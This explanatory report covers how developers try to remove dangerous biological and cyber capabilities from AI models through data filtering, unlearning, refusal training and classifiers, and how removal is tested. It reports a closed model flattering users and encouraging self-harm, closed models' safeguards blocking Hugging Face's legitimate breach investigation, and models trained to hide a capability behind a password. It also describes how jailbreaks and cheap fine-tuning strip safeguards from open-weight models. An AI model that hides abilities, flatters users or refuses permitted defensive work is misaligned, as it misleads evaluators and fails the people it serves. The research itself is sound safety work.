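# Removing dangerous capabilities from general-purpose AI models before they are misused

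## The question, and the points at which a developer can act

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that is trained on a broad body of data and can do many kinds of task, most of which its developer did not choose in advance. The knowledge of viruses that lets such a model help a virologist design a vaccine could also help another user make a pathogen more dangerous. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives this example and another from computer security, where the knowledge that lets a defender patch a serious software flaw also lets an attacker exploit it. Most users will never ask about either subject, but a few might, and some of those might mean harm.

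Two questions follow. The first is whether the developer can remove the dangerous capability (a capability is the ability to perform a particular type of task) without changing the rest of the model. Only experiments can settle this. The second is whether the mere possibility of misuse justifies removing the capability before any misuse has occurred. This is an ethical question, and biologists were debating a similar one well before anyone had built a model of this kind.

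### Training and release

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they hold what the model has learned. A large model has billions of them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Ordinary training spreads knowledge of any one subject across the whole network of weights, so nobody can cut virology out of a finished model like a chapter out of a textbook.

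Developers set a model's weights in stages. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026), an international survey of the evidence, describes how developers first collect, clean and curate raw data, much of it from the internet. Pretraining comes next and is by far the largest stage. The model receives trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each point. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. Most of a model's core knowledge appears to form during pretraining. Developers then fine-tune the pretrained model, which means training it further on a smaller body of data, to turn a text predictor into something that answers questions, follows instructions and declines certain requests. Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining, and anyone who has the weights can do it.

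The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, and users send text in and get text back. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. People often call open-weight models open source, but this usually overstates how open they are, since most developers publish neither the training data nor the training code.

A developer can publish the weights of a closed model later, but cannot recall weights it has already published. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million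 downloads a month, OpenAI could not have withdrawn the model.

There are still good reasons to publish weights. Researchers can study the model directly, hospitals can run it without sending patients' data elsewhere, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt it for themselves. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers have. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed the related claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. Both sides have commercial interests in the answer. The dispute is pressing because a capability that a company controls this year may be in a downloadable model next year. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the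 most capable closed ones by six to twelve months.

### Six points of intervention

A developer can act earliest by choosing the training data. If the developer leaves the more dangerous parts of virology out of the pretraining data, the capability may never form, leaving nothing for later users to reactivate. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, regard this as one of the most durable defences now available, but not as sufficient alone.

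A developer can also keep the data and shape what the weights learn from it. Anthropic and its collaborators at AE Studio have tried this on small experimental models, directing knowledge of each dangerous subject into a separate part of the model that the developer can later delete.

After pretraining, the developer can still alter the model. Unlearning changes the weights so that the model loses selected knowledge. Its appeal is that the developer doesn't have to pay for pretraining twice. But learned knowledge is hard to remove, and several unlearning methods have turned out to hide it instead.

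Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning. The developer shows the model many harmful requests, each paired with a polite refusal, until the model is likely to refuse similar requests. This changes the weights so that the model answers differently, but it doesn't remove what the model knows about viruses. *Deep Ignorance*, a post by EleutherAI, a non-profit group that trains and publishes open models, classes both refusal training and input filters as ways of suppressing knowledge.

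Screening does not change the main model's weights. A separate program, usually a smaller model called a classifier, checks each request before it reaches the main model and each answer before it reaches the user, and blocks whatever looks dangerous. Classifiers miss some dangerous content and block some that is harmless, and Anthropic concedes that developers find it difficult to make these protections robust without interfering with harmless requests.

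Finally, a developer can choose who gets access. A company with a closed model can check customers' identities, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It can also widen access in stages, as Z.AI, the Chinese developer that wrote its framework jointly with the safety organisation Concordia AI, did with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then broadened access, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

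Some of these measures change what the model can do, while others change only what it shows. A useful test is to imagine someone who has a copy of the weights, some technical skill and no intention of following rules. If the developer kept the material out of pretraining, or deleted the compartment that held it, this person has to teach the model the subject, which takes data, computing and some expertise. If the developer relied on refusal training, the person only has to stop the model from refusing. Screening and access rules don't hinder this person at all, because they aren't part of the weights. Unlearning is harder to classify. It aims to change what the model can do, but one has to try to recover the knowledge to find out whether a given method succeeds.

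### Why refusal training does not settle the matter

For a closed model, refusal training is one of several layers of protection. Attackers can get past it with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. But the developer can see many of these attempts, train the model against them, and block the people who make them, so refusal training may still be very useful even if it fails fairly often.

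Open release removes most of the protections described above. Users can switch off any filter that comes with the model. The developer cannot monitor them, and a repaired version helps only those who choose to install it. Only the protections in the weights stay with the model, and refusal training is a weak one. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo it. Fine-tuning on common, harmless data has also weakened safeguards by accident.

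Steph Guerra leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American research institute, and her team tested several open-weight models. She says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that the models' capabilities were quite close to those of the leading models, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. In May 2026 tests, the Financial Times stripped the safeguards from Llama 3.3, an open-weight Meta model, in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. Its report appeared in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

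The low cost of removing a model's safeguards matters less than the fact that only one person has to do it. That person can publish the modified model, and everyone else can then download a version that never refuses. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They add that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful modification onerous. Refusal training does poorly even by that more modest standard.

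None of this shows how much harm would follow. As Guerra points out, getting information out of a model is only a small step. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test an agent, and release it, facing technical and operational barriers throughout. The largest open-weight models also take substantial computing power to run and fine-tune, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. These are reasons to doubt that a model stripped of its safeguards would quickly lead to catastrophe. But a model that declines to discuss a subject may still be able to discuss it, and a developer who wants assurance that the ability is gone before publishing the weights has to act on the training data, the learning process or the trained weights.

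### The dual-use dilemma

A developer who can remove dangerous knowledge from a model has to consider what else would be lost, because that knowledge often has many good uses. Things that serve both beneficial and harmful purposes are usually called "dual-use". In *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, the philosophers Miller and Selgelid (2007) write that the dilemma arises because the same research sometimes has the potential for bad uses as well as good ones.

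Miller and Selgelid's main example is a 2001 study in which Australian scientists altered a mild mousepox virus, hoping to make mice sterile, because mice periodically breed out of control in parts of Australia. The altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. This suggested that a similar change might produce a smallpox virus able to overcome vaccination, and the scientists published the result. They meant no harm, and the dilemma arose from what other people might do with their work. Miller and Selgelid therefore distinguish the original users of research, who use it for the purposes the researchers intended, from secondary users, who use it for other purposes.

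Sharing such a result can do harm by showing a would-be attacker what is possible and perhaps how to do it. The harm in withholding it is easier to overlook. Other scientists cannot check the finding, and those who would develop a vaccine or treatment against the new danger may not learn that it exists. In a recent parallel from computing, safeguards on AI models withheld a capability from the victim of an intrusion. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, but their safeguards flagged the work as an attack and blocked it. CBS News reports that the company turned to open-weight models.

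One objection to withholding is that it comes too late. Ian Ramshaw, one of the mousepox scientists, has argued that the published literature already contains more than enough for anyone determined to cause devastation. Miller and Selgelid reply that information scattered across papers differs from a book that gathers those papers and explains their implications for weapons, and that many people who accept the papers would object to the book. They wrote long before current models existed, but their reply applies directly to these models, because a model trained on the scattered papers that can explain them on request is much closer to the book.

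Another difficulty is that a competitor may publish a model with the capability that a developer has removed. Selgelid (2009), in *Governance of dual-use research*, describes a similar problem in the early days of atomic physics. Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their results on the chain reaction secret, but other physicists made and published similar discoveries anyway. How much this weakens the case for removal depends on how many competitors there are and how soon they catch up. A gap of six to twelve months makes the problem serious.

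Taken literally, the 2007 definition covers almost all knowledge, since someone could misuse nearly any of it. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, adds the condition that the risk of misuse must be high enough to make it unclear whether one may go ahead. Under this narrower definition, a model's knowledge of cooking raises no problem, even though a poisoner might use it, but its knowledge of how to make a virus resist vaccines clearly does.

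Miller and Selgelid favor neither openness nor secrecy in general. If someone found an easy way to make a microbe as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox, they would restrict the finding at least until a vaccine or treatment was widely available, while sharing it confidentially with scientists who could develop one. They also warn against treating openness and secrecy as the only choices. It may be possible to publish a result in a form that outsiders cannot replicate and give the full details only to people with security clearance. A model developer has a similar option, perhaps a better one than a journal editor has. It can release a model without the dangerous capability to everyone and keep one that has it for vetted laboratories. This arrangement protects nobody if users can still bring out the capability in the public version.

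## What a latent capability is, and what counts as removing it

A model that people say "can't" help with an attack may lack the ability, may have the ability but refuse, or may produce an answer that a filter stops before it reaches the user. A developer who plans to publish the weights has to know which is the case.

### Knowing, being able, being inclined and being allowed

A model may know facts about breaking into a computer through a flaw in one of its programs without being able to do it. For example, it may explain what a buffer overflow is (a flaw that lets an oversized input spill into memory where it doesn't belong) and list well-known attacks that used one. A model with the ability can take a program that nobody has written about, find the flaw, and write code to exploit it, and it succeeds more often than luck would explain. An able model may still not be inclined to do this,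 because refusal training has made it decline nearly every such request. And a model that is both able and inclined may not be allowed to do it, because a classifier blocks the answer or the company has closed the user's account.

Testers can easily confuse a model's knowledge with ability. A model that has memorised a published attack can reproduce it when the test uses the same program. In the philosophical paper *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) describe a man who correctly separates Ming vases from forgeries only because he has seen these vases before and remembers their labels. They propose varying the question and checking that the answer changes if, and only if, the variation matters to the task. A model that is really adding will still answer 57 when 23 + 34 is written as "23 plus 34", but not when it becomes 24 + 34. For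 the intrusion task, a tester might rename the program's variables, which should make no difference, and then move the flaw, which should change the attack.

The opposite mistake is to treat a failed test as proof that the ability is missing. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity appears on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that cannot answer a psychological test in the required format. The probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may still reveal the competence the test was meant to measure.

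### A working definition

Elicitation is any effort to bring out what a model can do, through prompting, tools or fine-tuning. It can be as simple as wording a question better. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common methods: prompting a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse, and fine-tuning a model on the particular dangerous task.

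Let E(M, T, B) be the best performance on task T that anyone can get from model M with budget B. The budget covers data, computing and skill, and is measured in dollars for convenience, though money doesn't always buy skill. A budget of zero means ordinary use, in which a person simply asks the model. A capability is latent if E is low at zero budget and high at an affordable one. Its recovery cost is the smallest budget at which E reaches whatever level counts as success.

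Removal needs a comparison. Let M₀ be a comparable model that never learned the task. A developer has removed the capability from M, up to budget B, if

E(M, T, b) ≤ E(M₀, T, b) for every budget b from zero to B.

If the capability no longer appears in ordinary use but remains in the weights, the developer has only suppressed it. The sign of suppression is that M outperforms M₀ at some budget.

Suppose a developer tries to remove a model's ability to break into computers, then tests the model on 100 exercises. Each number below is an invented count of the exercises a model solves.

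| Spent on elicitation | Original model | Treated model | Model that never learned the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 70 | 4 | 4 |
| $10 | 72 | 5 | 5 |
| $100 | 75 | 60 | 8 |
| $10,000 | 80 | 78 | 78 |

At 10 dollars the treated model passes, since it does no better than the model that never learned the task. At 100 dollars it fails badly. If solving 50 exercises counts as success, its recovery cost is between 10 and 100 dollars. At 10,000 dollars the two models perform the same again, because that much money is enough to teach the task from scratch. But the developer can't claim removal up to 10,000 dollars, since an attacker could recover most of the ability for 100 dollars.

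The last row also shows why the definition needs M₀. With enough data and training, someone can teach a model almost anything that similar models can do. If removal meant that nobody could ever restore the ability, no method would achieve it, not even leaving the material out of pretraining.

The difference between bringing out an ability and teaching it is partly one of information. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model absorbs during fine-tuning. They record the model's error on each training example just before it learns from that example, subtract the finished model's average error on new examples, and add up the differences:

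EDL = Σ (error on example i before learning from it − final error on new examples)

Suppose fine-tuning reduces the error of two models from 3 bits per example to 0.5. The first model gets there after one example, so its total error above the final level is 2.5 bits. The second averages 1 bit above its final error over a thousand examples, for a total of 1,000 bits. The two models scored the same before fine-tuning, but the first probably had the ability already. A fast drop in error can also mean that the model has only learned the format of the answers, which Donoway and colleagues treat as a separate effect.

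Experiments suggest that eliciting a latent capability can be very easy. *Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has a capability, a few bits in a single example are often enough to elicit a large fraction of its best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. A suppressed capability may therefore be much easier to recover than its test scores suggest.

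This working definition leaves someone to decide what counts as affordable, and a sum that stops a hobbyist will not stop a government. Recovery costs also fall as computing gets cheaper and people discover new techniques. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that latent capabilities have been brought out in many models, sometimes long after release. To compare elicitation techniques, they trained models to hide a capability until someone enters a password. A tester without the password may spend a great deal and find nothing, even though anyone who knows it can recover the capability for free. E is the best that anyone can get, so it includes what someone with the password can get.

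The reference model is a bigger practical problem. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, base the strictest standard on a hypothetical model retrained on everything except the unwanted data. Exact unlearning requires the treated model's weights to follow the same probability distribution as the retrained model's, which is a much stronger condition than agreement on a finite set of prompts. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, reserve the term "true forgetting" for equivalence to such a retrained model, and none of the families of methods they reviewed achieves it. The working definition is weaker because it compares only performance on the task. It still needs M₀, though, and for a large model that means paying for pretraining again. It also isn't always clear which data to leave out, since, as Xu and colleagues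 point out, a capability may come from training records that nobody has identified.

### Abilities as dispositions

A thin glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Philosophers call such a property a disposition, meaning that it concerns what would happen under certain conditions, whether or not they ever arise. On the simplest analysis, which *Extended Intelligence* (2022) quotes from the philosopher David Lewis, a thing is disposed to respond in some way to a stimulus if and only if it would respond that way were it to undergo the stimulus. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, and anyone who unpacks it should be careful with it. But it wouldn't break if dropped in the foam, so the simple analysis wrongly implies that it isn't fragile.

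Philosophers say that the foam masks the fragility, and Harding and Sharadin apply the idea to content filters. They take a model to be its weights and architecture, and treat everything around it, including filters, as conditions under which someone runs it. If a filter caught every harmful answer, the combination of model and filter would lack the harmful ability, but the model would still have it. This is why, in the intrusion example, we can't infer what the model is able to do from a rule about what it is allowed to do.

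On their own account, a model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A model tries to add, in their sense, when adding is the best explanation of its output, so trying doesn't require a will. The test with the altered sums is one way to check. On this account, refusal training makes a model try less often to produce harmful material but leaves its rate of success when it does try more or less unchanged. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts the definition, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) cites the related complaint that evaluators too often treat poor performance as a lack of competence.

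Harding and Sharadin raise a problem for their own account. Suppose refusal training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the ability had gone. Philosophers know the same problem from human cases, such as a person who would dance well if she tried but is always too nervous to try. As a possible fix, Harding and Sharadin suggest that an ability also requires some action to be practically available to the model, meaning that the model is fairly likely to produce it.

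For open-weight models, the more serious gap concerns fine-tuning. If a model is its weights, changing them produces a different model, and what the new model can do isn't strictly a fact about the old one. Grinding down a thick glass can make it fragile, but that hardly shows it was fragile before. Harding and Sharadin accept that success after very little fine-tuning is indirect evidence that the original model had the ability, and they suggest the compute required as a natural measure of how hard the ability is to elicit. The working definition builds on that suggestion. It counts fine-tuning as elicitation because people who download a model can and do change it, and it relies on the comparison with M₀ to separate ability that was already in the weights from ability that the fine-tuning supplied.

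A stricter definition of capability depends on what is inside the model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes one conception on which a model has the capability to add if any circuit within it can perform addition, regardless of whether or when that circuit is active. By this definition, a capability could remain in the weights even if it were harder to bring out than to teach again. That may be an accurate description of the model, but it matters less to a developer, because an attacker would gain nothing by recovering such a capability instead of retraining it.

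### Testing the tests

Researchers have several techniques for checking whether unlearning removed something or merely hid it, but for a long time nobody had tested them on models where the right answer was known. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built such models. He invented 156 people and gave each a birth city from a list of 12. The models were meant to learn about 108 of these people, then forget 48 and retain the other 60. No model learned about the remaining 48 people, who served as a control group.

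Kaleem then made three kinds of reference model from each of two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base. The "present" model learned the facts and kept them. The "absent" model had the same training without the 48 people to be forgotten. To make the "suppressed" models, Kaleem trained the present model to stop giving the answers while freezing its lower layers. Those layers process every input as before, so the facts must still be there. He compared the suppressed models with the absent one only once the suppressed models gave the forgotten answers at most 15 percent of the time, still did well on the retained people, and had not become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

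Asking questions identifies the present model immediately, but distinguishing a suppressed model from the absent one is harder. Kaleem scored each technique by the probability that its reading for a randomly chosen forgotten person in the suppressed model would exceed its reading for a separately chosen one in the absent model. A score near 0 or 1 means the technique can distinguish the two models, while 0.5 means it cannot.

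| Technique | Score, suppressed against absent |
|---|---|
| Asking the trained questions | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Asking paraphrased questions | 0.51 to 0.58 |
| Linear probe at the last layer | 0.81 to 0.89 |
| Logit lens at the middle layers | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| Relearning | 0.65 to 0.80 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.10 to 0.17 |

Asking the model questions was almost useless. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read the answer from the model's internal signals, did much better. So did the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the signals at an earlier layer. For the relearning test, Kaleem retrained the model on half of the forgotten people and checked whether it improved on the other half. The cities are arbitrary, so learning where one invented person was born gives no clue about where another was born. Unusual improvement on the other half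 therefore suggests that the model retains some of the old facts.

The probability test worked because unlearning made a person's correct city far less likely than it would be in a model that had never learned about that person. Such a model should not assign the true city an especially low probability. On GPT-2, the absent model's average log-probability for the correct city corresponded to about one chance in 8,000, compared with about one in 10²⁰ for one of the suppressed models. Some of this drop was general damage, since the probabilities also fell for people whom no model had ever learned about, but they fell further for the forgotten people.

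How far a model's internal signals move is a poor measure of what information they still contain. An earlier, unpublished version of the study used a rule that counted a change as specific to the forgotten facts if the signals for the forgotten people moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for the control group. On GPT-2, the rule wrongly rejected a method that provably erases all the information a linear probe could use. On Qwen3, it wrongly accepted a suppressed model in which 27 of the 28 layers were unchanged.

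Kaleem then took the techniques that had passed and applied them to models treated with two real unlearning methods, where they gave conflicting results. On Qwen3, linear probes did little or no better on the treated models than on the absent model, which suggests that the facts were gone. But the treated models relearned the facts faster than the absent model did, and one relearned them faster than the present model. Under the working definition, relearning deserves more weight here because it measures what someone can recover by using resources, which is the quantity that E describes. It is a good sign when probes find little, but an attacker who has the weights can use other methods too.

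These results call for some caution because they come from a single-author preprint on very small models, and the facts tested are single words, which are very different from the ability to design a virus or attack a network. Freezing the lower layers is only one way to hide something. Kaleem ran the relearning test against only one absent model, so he could not say how much its results vary by chance, and for one of the two methods the relearning difference was modest. The finding about behavioural tests is the firmest, because one clear case of a model that holds the facts and still passes the tests is enough to establish it.

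### Why nobody can show that a capability is absent

E is the best result that anyone could get with a given budget. A tester tries only some of the possible methods, so their best result is a lower bound on E and may be well below it. One success is enough to show that the model has the capability, but even a hundred failures don't prove that it lacks it. Testing can also underestimate the reference model, so a fair comparison has to put as much effort into M₀ as into the treated model.

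A model may fail a test because the test itself is faulty. Kaleem found that an earlier version of his software had fed GPT-2 its questions at shifted positions, which made the model appear to know only about a third of the facts. After he fixed the error, the same model answered everything correctly. The low scores alone did not reveal the problem, and a tester hoping to see forgetting might have had little reason to look for it.

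The difficulty remains even when researchers look inside the model. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) took a network small enough for them to trace each feature of its input and trained it to stop reporting one feature. Its output for that feature fell almost to zero. When they kept the earlier part of the network frozen, restoring a single number, the bias that sets the output's threshold, to its old value raised the network's ability to detect the feature from 0.505 to 0.815 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. When they let the earlier part change as well, restoring that number no longer helped. A linear probe then found almost nothing, which would have suggested that the feature was gone, but more flexible probes still detected traces of it.

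They also found a false recovery. Another change to the network made the output for the hidden feature larger, but the output was even larger when the feature was missing. A tester who looked only at inputs containing the feature would have concluded that the capability had been recovered. A recovery test therefore has to include cases where the right answer is "no", or it may find capabilities that aren't there.

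In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) tried to design a test that certifies removal, and then audited it. With their original pass mark, even a model retrained without the facts failed in most cases. After recalibration, the test certified a model in about a third of cases and declined to decide in the rest. An attack that only lowered the scores of the forbidden answers still got past the tests in a quarter of cases. They conclude that a certificate is worthless unless the test can also return "uncertified".

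A negative result is still useful if the developer states what it covers. No test can establish that a capability has been removed, but a developer can support the narrower claim that specialists spent 100 dollars on prompting, fine-tuning and relearning, and got no more out of the treated model than out of one that had never learned the task. The claim is stronger if the same specialists have first shown that they can find capabilities someone else deliberately hid, as in the password experiments. It doesn't cover someone with 1,000 dollars, or a technique nobody has thought of yet.

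## Filtering the training data so that the capability does not form

Tests of a finished model can't prove that a capability is absent, which is one reason to try to keep it from forming. Data filtering does this by leaving the dangerous material out of pretraining. A perfect filter would produce the reference model M₀, with nothing in the weights to recover. Real filters let some of the material through, and anyone who downloads the model can try to teach it what is missing. The value of filtering depends on how much of the capability it prevents, what else the model loses, and how much effort it takes to teach the missing subject later.

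### A filtering pipeline, step by step

A pretraining corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents, far more than experts could read. For *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford to build a filter that passes most documents with little computation and examines only the doubtful ones closely. It targeted biology that served as a proxy for the knowledge someone would need to make a biological weapon. The proxy material is fairly harmless, so the researchers could publish both their models and their results.

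The filter starts with a list of technical terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the target subject. A simple program then counted those terms in every document in the corpus. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stayed in without further checks. These made up about 92 percent of the corpus, since most documents are unlikely to mention pathogens.

A word list can't distinguish a leaflet that mentions pathogens while telling people to cover their coughs from instructions for growing a pathogen, so the next step uses a classifier. EleutherAI fine-tuned a small language model on about 198,000 labelled examples to estimate the probability that a document was unsafe, then removed the documents that scored above a chosen threshold. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the main model.

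EleutherAI tested two versions of the filter. The strong filter used only the word list and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.42 percent of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36 percent in a final stage that uses higher-quality text. The weak filter worked the same way in the main part, but in the final stage it also used the classifier and removed only 4.96 percent. EleutherAI then pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The filtered models were trained on as much text as the unfiltered one, so the quantity of text could not explain a difference between them.

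Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They compared several ways of scoring documents. The one that needed the least compute counted names from a list of sensitive terms. Another used a model trained on dangerous text, and treated a document as probably dangerous if this model predicted it much better than an ordinary model did. A large language model with written instructions on what to flag did best in their tests, but running it over a whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, that did almost as well.

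### Two kinds of error

A filter can keep harmful text or throw away useful text, and the threshold determines how often it does each. Imagine a corpus of one million documents, 1,000 of which are dangerous, and a classifier that gives these invented results:

| Remove documents scoring above | Dangerous documents removed | Dangerous documents kept | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
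| 0.9 | 700 | 300 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 950 | 50 | 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 995 | 5 | 150,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 removes 250 more dangerous documents, but also 18,000 more harmless ones. Lowering it again removes only 45 more dangerous documents and another 130,000 harmless ones. No threshold can separate the two groups, because some harmless documents score higher than some dangerous ones. Changing the threshold therefore reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, while a better classifier can reduce both.

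The harmless documents that a filter removes tend to come from subjects close to the one it targets. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology. For some dual-use documents, neither keeping nor removing them is the correct decision.

A classifier's test scores may also be a poor guide to how well it filters. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test on, so they had a language model write some. The large model with written instructions scored best on these. But when they added it to the real filter as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the artificial documents were too different from real web pages.

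Even a small amount of dangerous text that gets past the filter may matter. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a few words of it. If such short passages can teach a model something, a filter that keeps or removes whole documents is a problem. When a long, otherwise harmless article contains one dangerous paragraph, the filter must either keep that paragraph or remove the whole article.

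Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to learn anything dangerous, so they used medicine as the forget domain (the subject on which performance is meant to fall). The retain domain, where performance should stay the same, was everything else, and biology was the part of it closest to medicine. Their classifier used the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security depending on the context. In one version, the medical words stayed in the text, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them. Across a range of thresholds, token filtering lowered performance in biology less than document filtering did for the same drop in medicine.

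The researchers' best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11 percent of tokens. When they deliberately added more labelling errors, the filter became much less effective, and the first few errors did the most harm. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text and training a larger model, which can learn the harmless subjects from the text that remains. But more aggressive filters also reduced performance on everything else.

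### How much ability filtering prevents

Chen and colleagues report that their filter reduced performance on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 percent. The questions were multiple-choice with four options, so a model that knows nothing should still get 25 percent right. The unfiltered model got 33.7 percent right and the filtered one 30.8 percent. Only the part above 25 percent counts as knowledge, which gives

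relative reduction = 1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33.

The absolute drop was 2.9 percentage points. If a model can answer some of the questions and guesses the rest, these scores correspond to being able to answer about 12 questions in 100 without the filter and about 8 with it. Chen and colleagues give a margin of 0.4 points on each accuracy, so the filter could have reduced the number of questions the model can answer by anywhere from 25 to 41 percent. The filter was selective, because the filtered model was not significantly worse at general knowledge, prose or code. But the unfiltered model could answer few of the questions to begin with, and the filtered one could still answer about two-thirds as many.

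EleutherAI's filter had a larger effect. Its unfiltered model correctly answered about half the questions on a public test of the stand-in biology. When the researchers removed the answer options from the prompt and checked which answer each model assigned the highest probability, the filtered models did no better than chance. With the options visible, filtering lowered scores less than a safeguard added after pretraining did. EleutherAI measured no loss in subjects unrelated to biology.

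Rathi and Radford trained models of between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, then calculated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. At the largest size, the model with medical tokens removed from its training data did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It could still produce medical words but rarely used them correctly. For example, one filtered model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

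These results come from models of ordinary text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study involving the UK AI Security Institute, tested the method on models that learn from sequences of amino acids much as other language models learn from sentences. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Maiwald and colleagues defined six nested tiers of material to exclude:

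| Tier | Proteins in the tier |
|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms |
| 1 | All viral proteins |
| 2 | Proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals, plants and fungi |
| 3 | Proteins of viruses that infect humans |
| 4 | Proteins of viral pathogens of concern |
| 5 | Proteins of influenza A |

They trained filtered models for the four broadest tiers, with 8 million to 3 billion weights, and compared each with an unfiltered model of the same size. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. A small amount of filtering produced most of this effect. At 650 million weights, tier 0 removed 42 times as many proteins as tier 3 (4.8 percent of the data against 0.11 percent), but the loss of performance was only 1.6 times as large.

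The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, as Rathi and Radford had also found. One test measured how well a model's predictions about mutations correlated with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with tier 1 filtering. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. The effect was uneven across virus families. Among those with enough test data, retroviruses accounted for about three-quarters of the largest tier 1 model's loss in predicting viral sequences. In the mutation test, they were the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that filtering had any effect.

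### What it costs to put the knowledge back

EleutherAI and its partners fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps, each one a small adjustment of the weights, on about 300 million tokens of text on the target subject. The models resisted this training much better than models with earlier safeguards, which fine-tuning could consistently undo within several hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid the safeguards that EleutherAI had added after pretraining for comparison. When the results first came out in August 2025, co-author Stephen Casper said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts", which is a stronger claim than the experiments support.

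EleutherAI itself doubts that this is enough, since anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands more. Maiwald and colleagues have since estimated that one full run of EleutherAI's fine-tuning would take close to ten hours on a single H200, a high-end AI processor, and cost about 50 dollars. They conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than 100 dollars. They assume that 10,000 steps are enough to recover the lost performance, while EleutherAI presents that number as the limit up to which its models resisted. Even ten times as much training, however, would cost only about 500 dollars.

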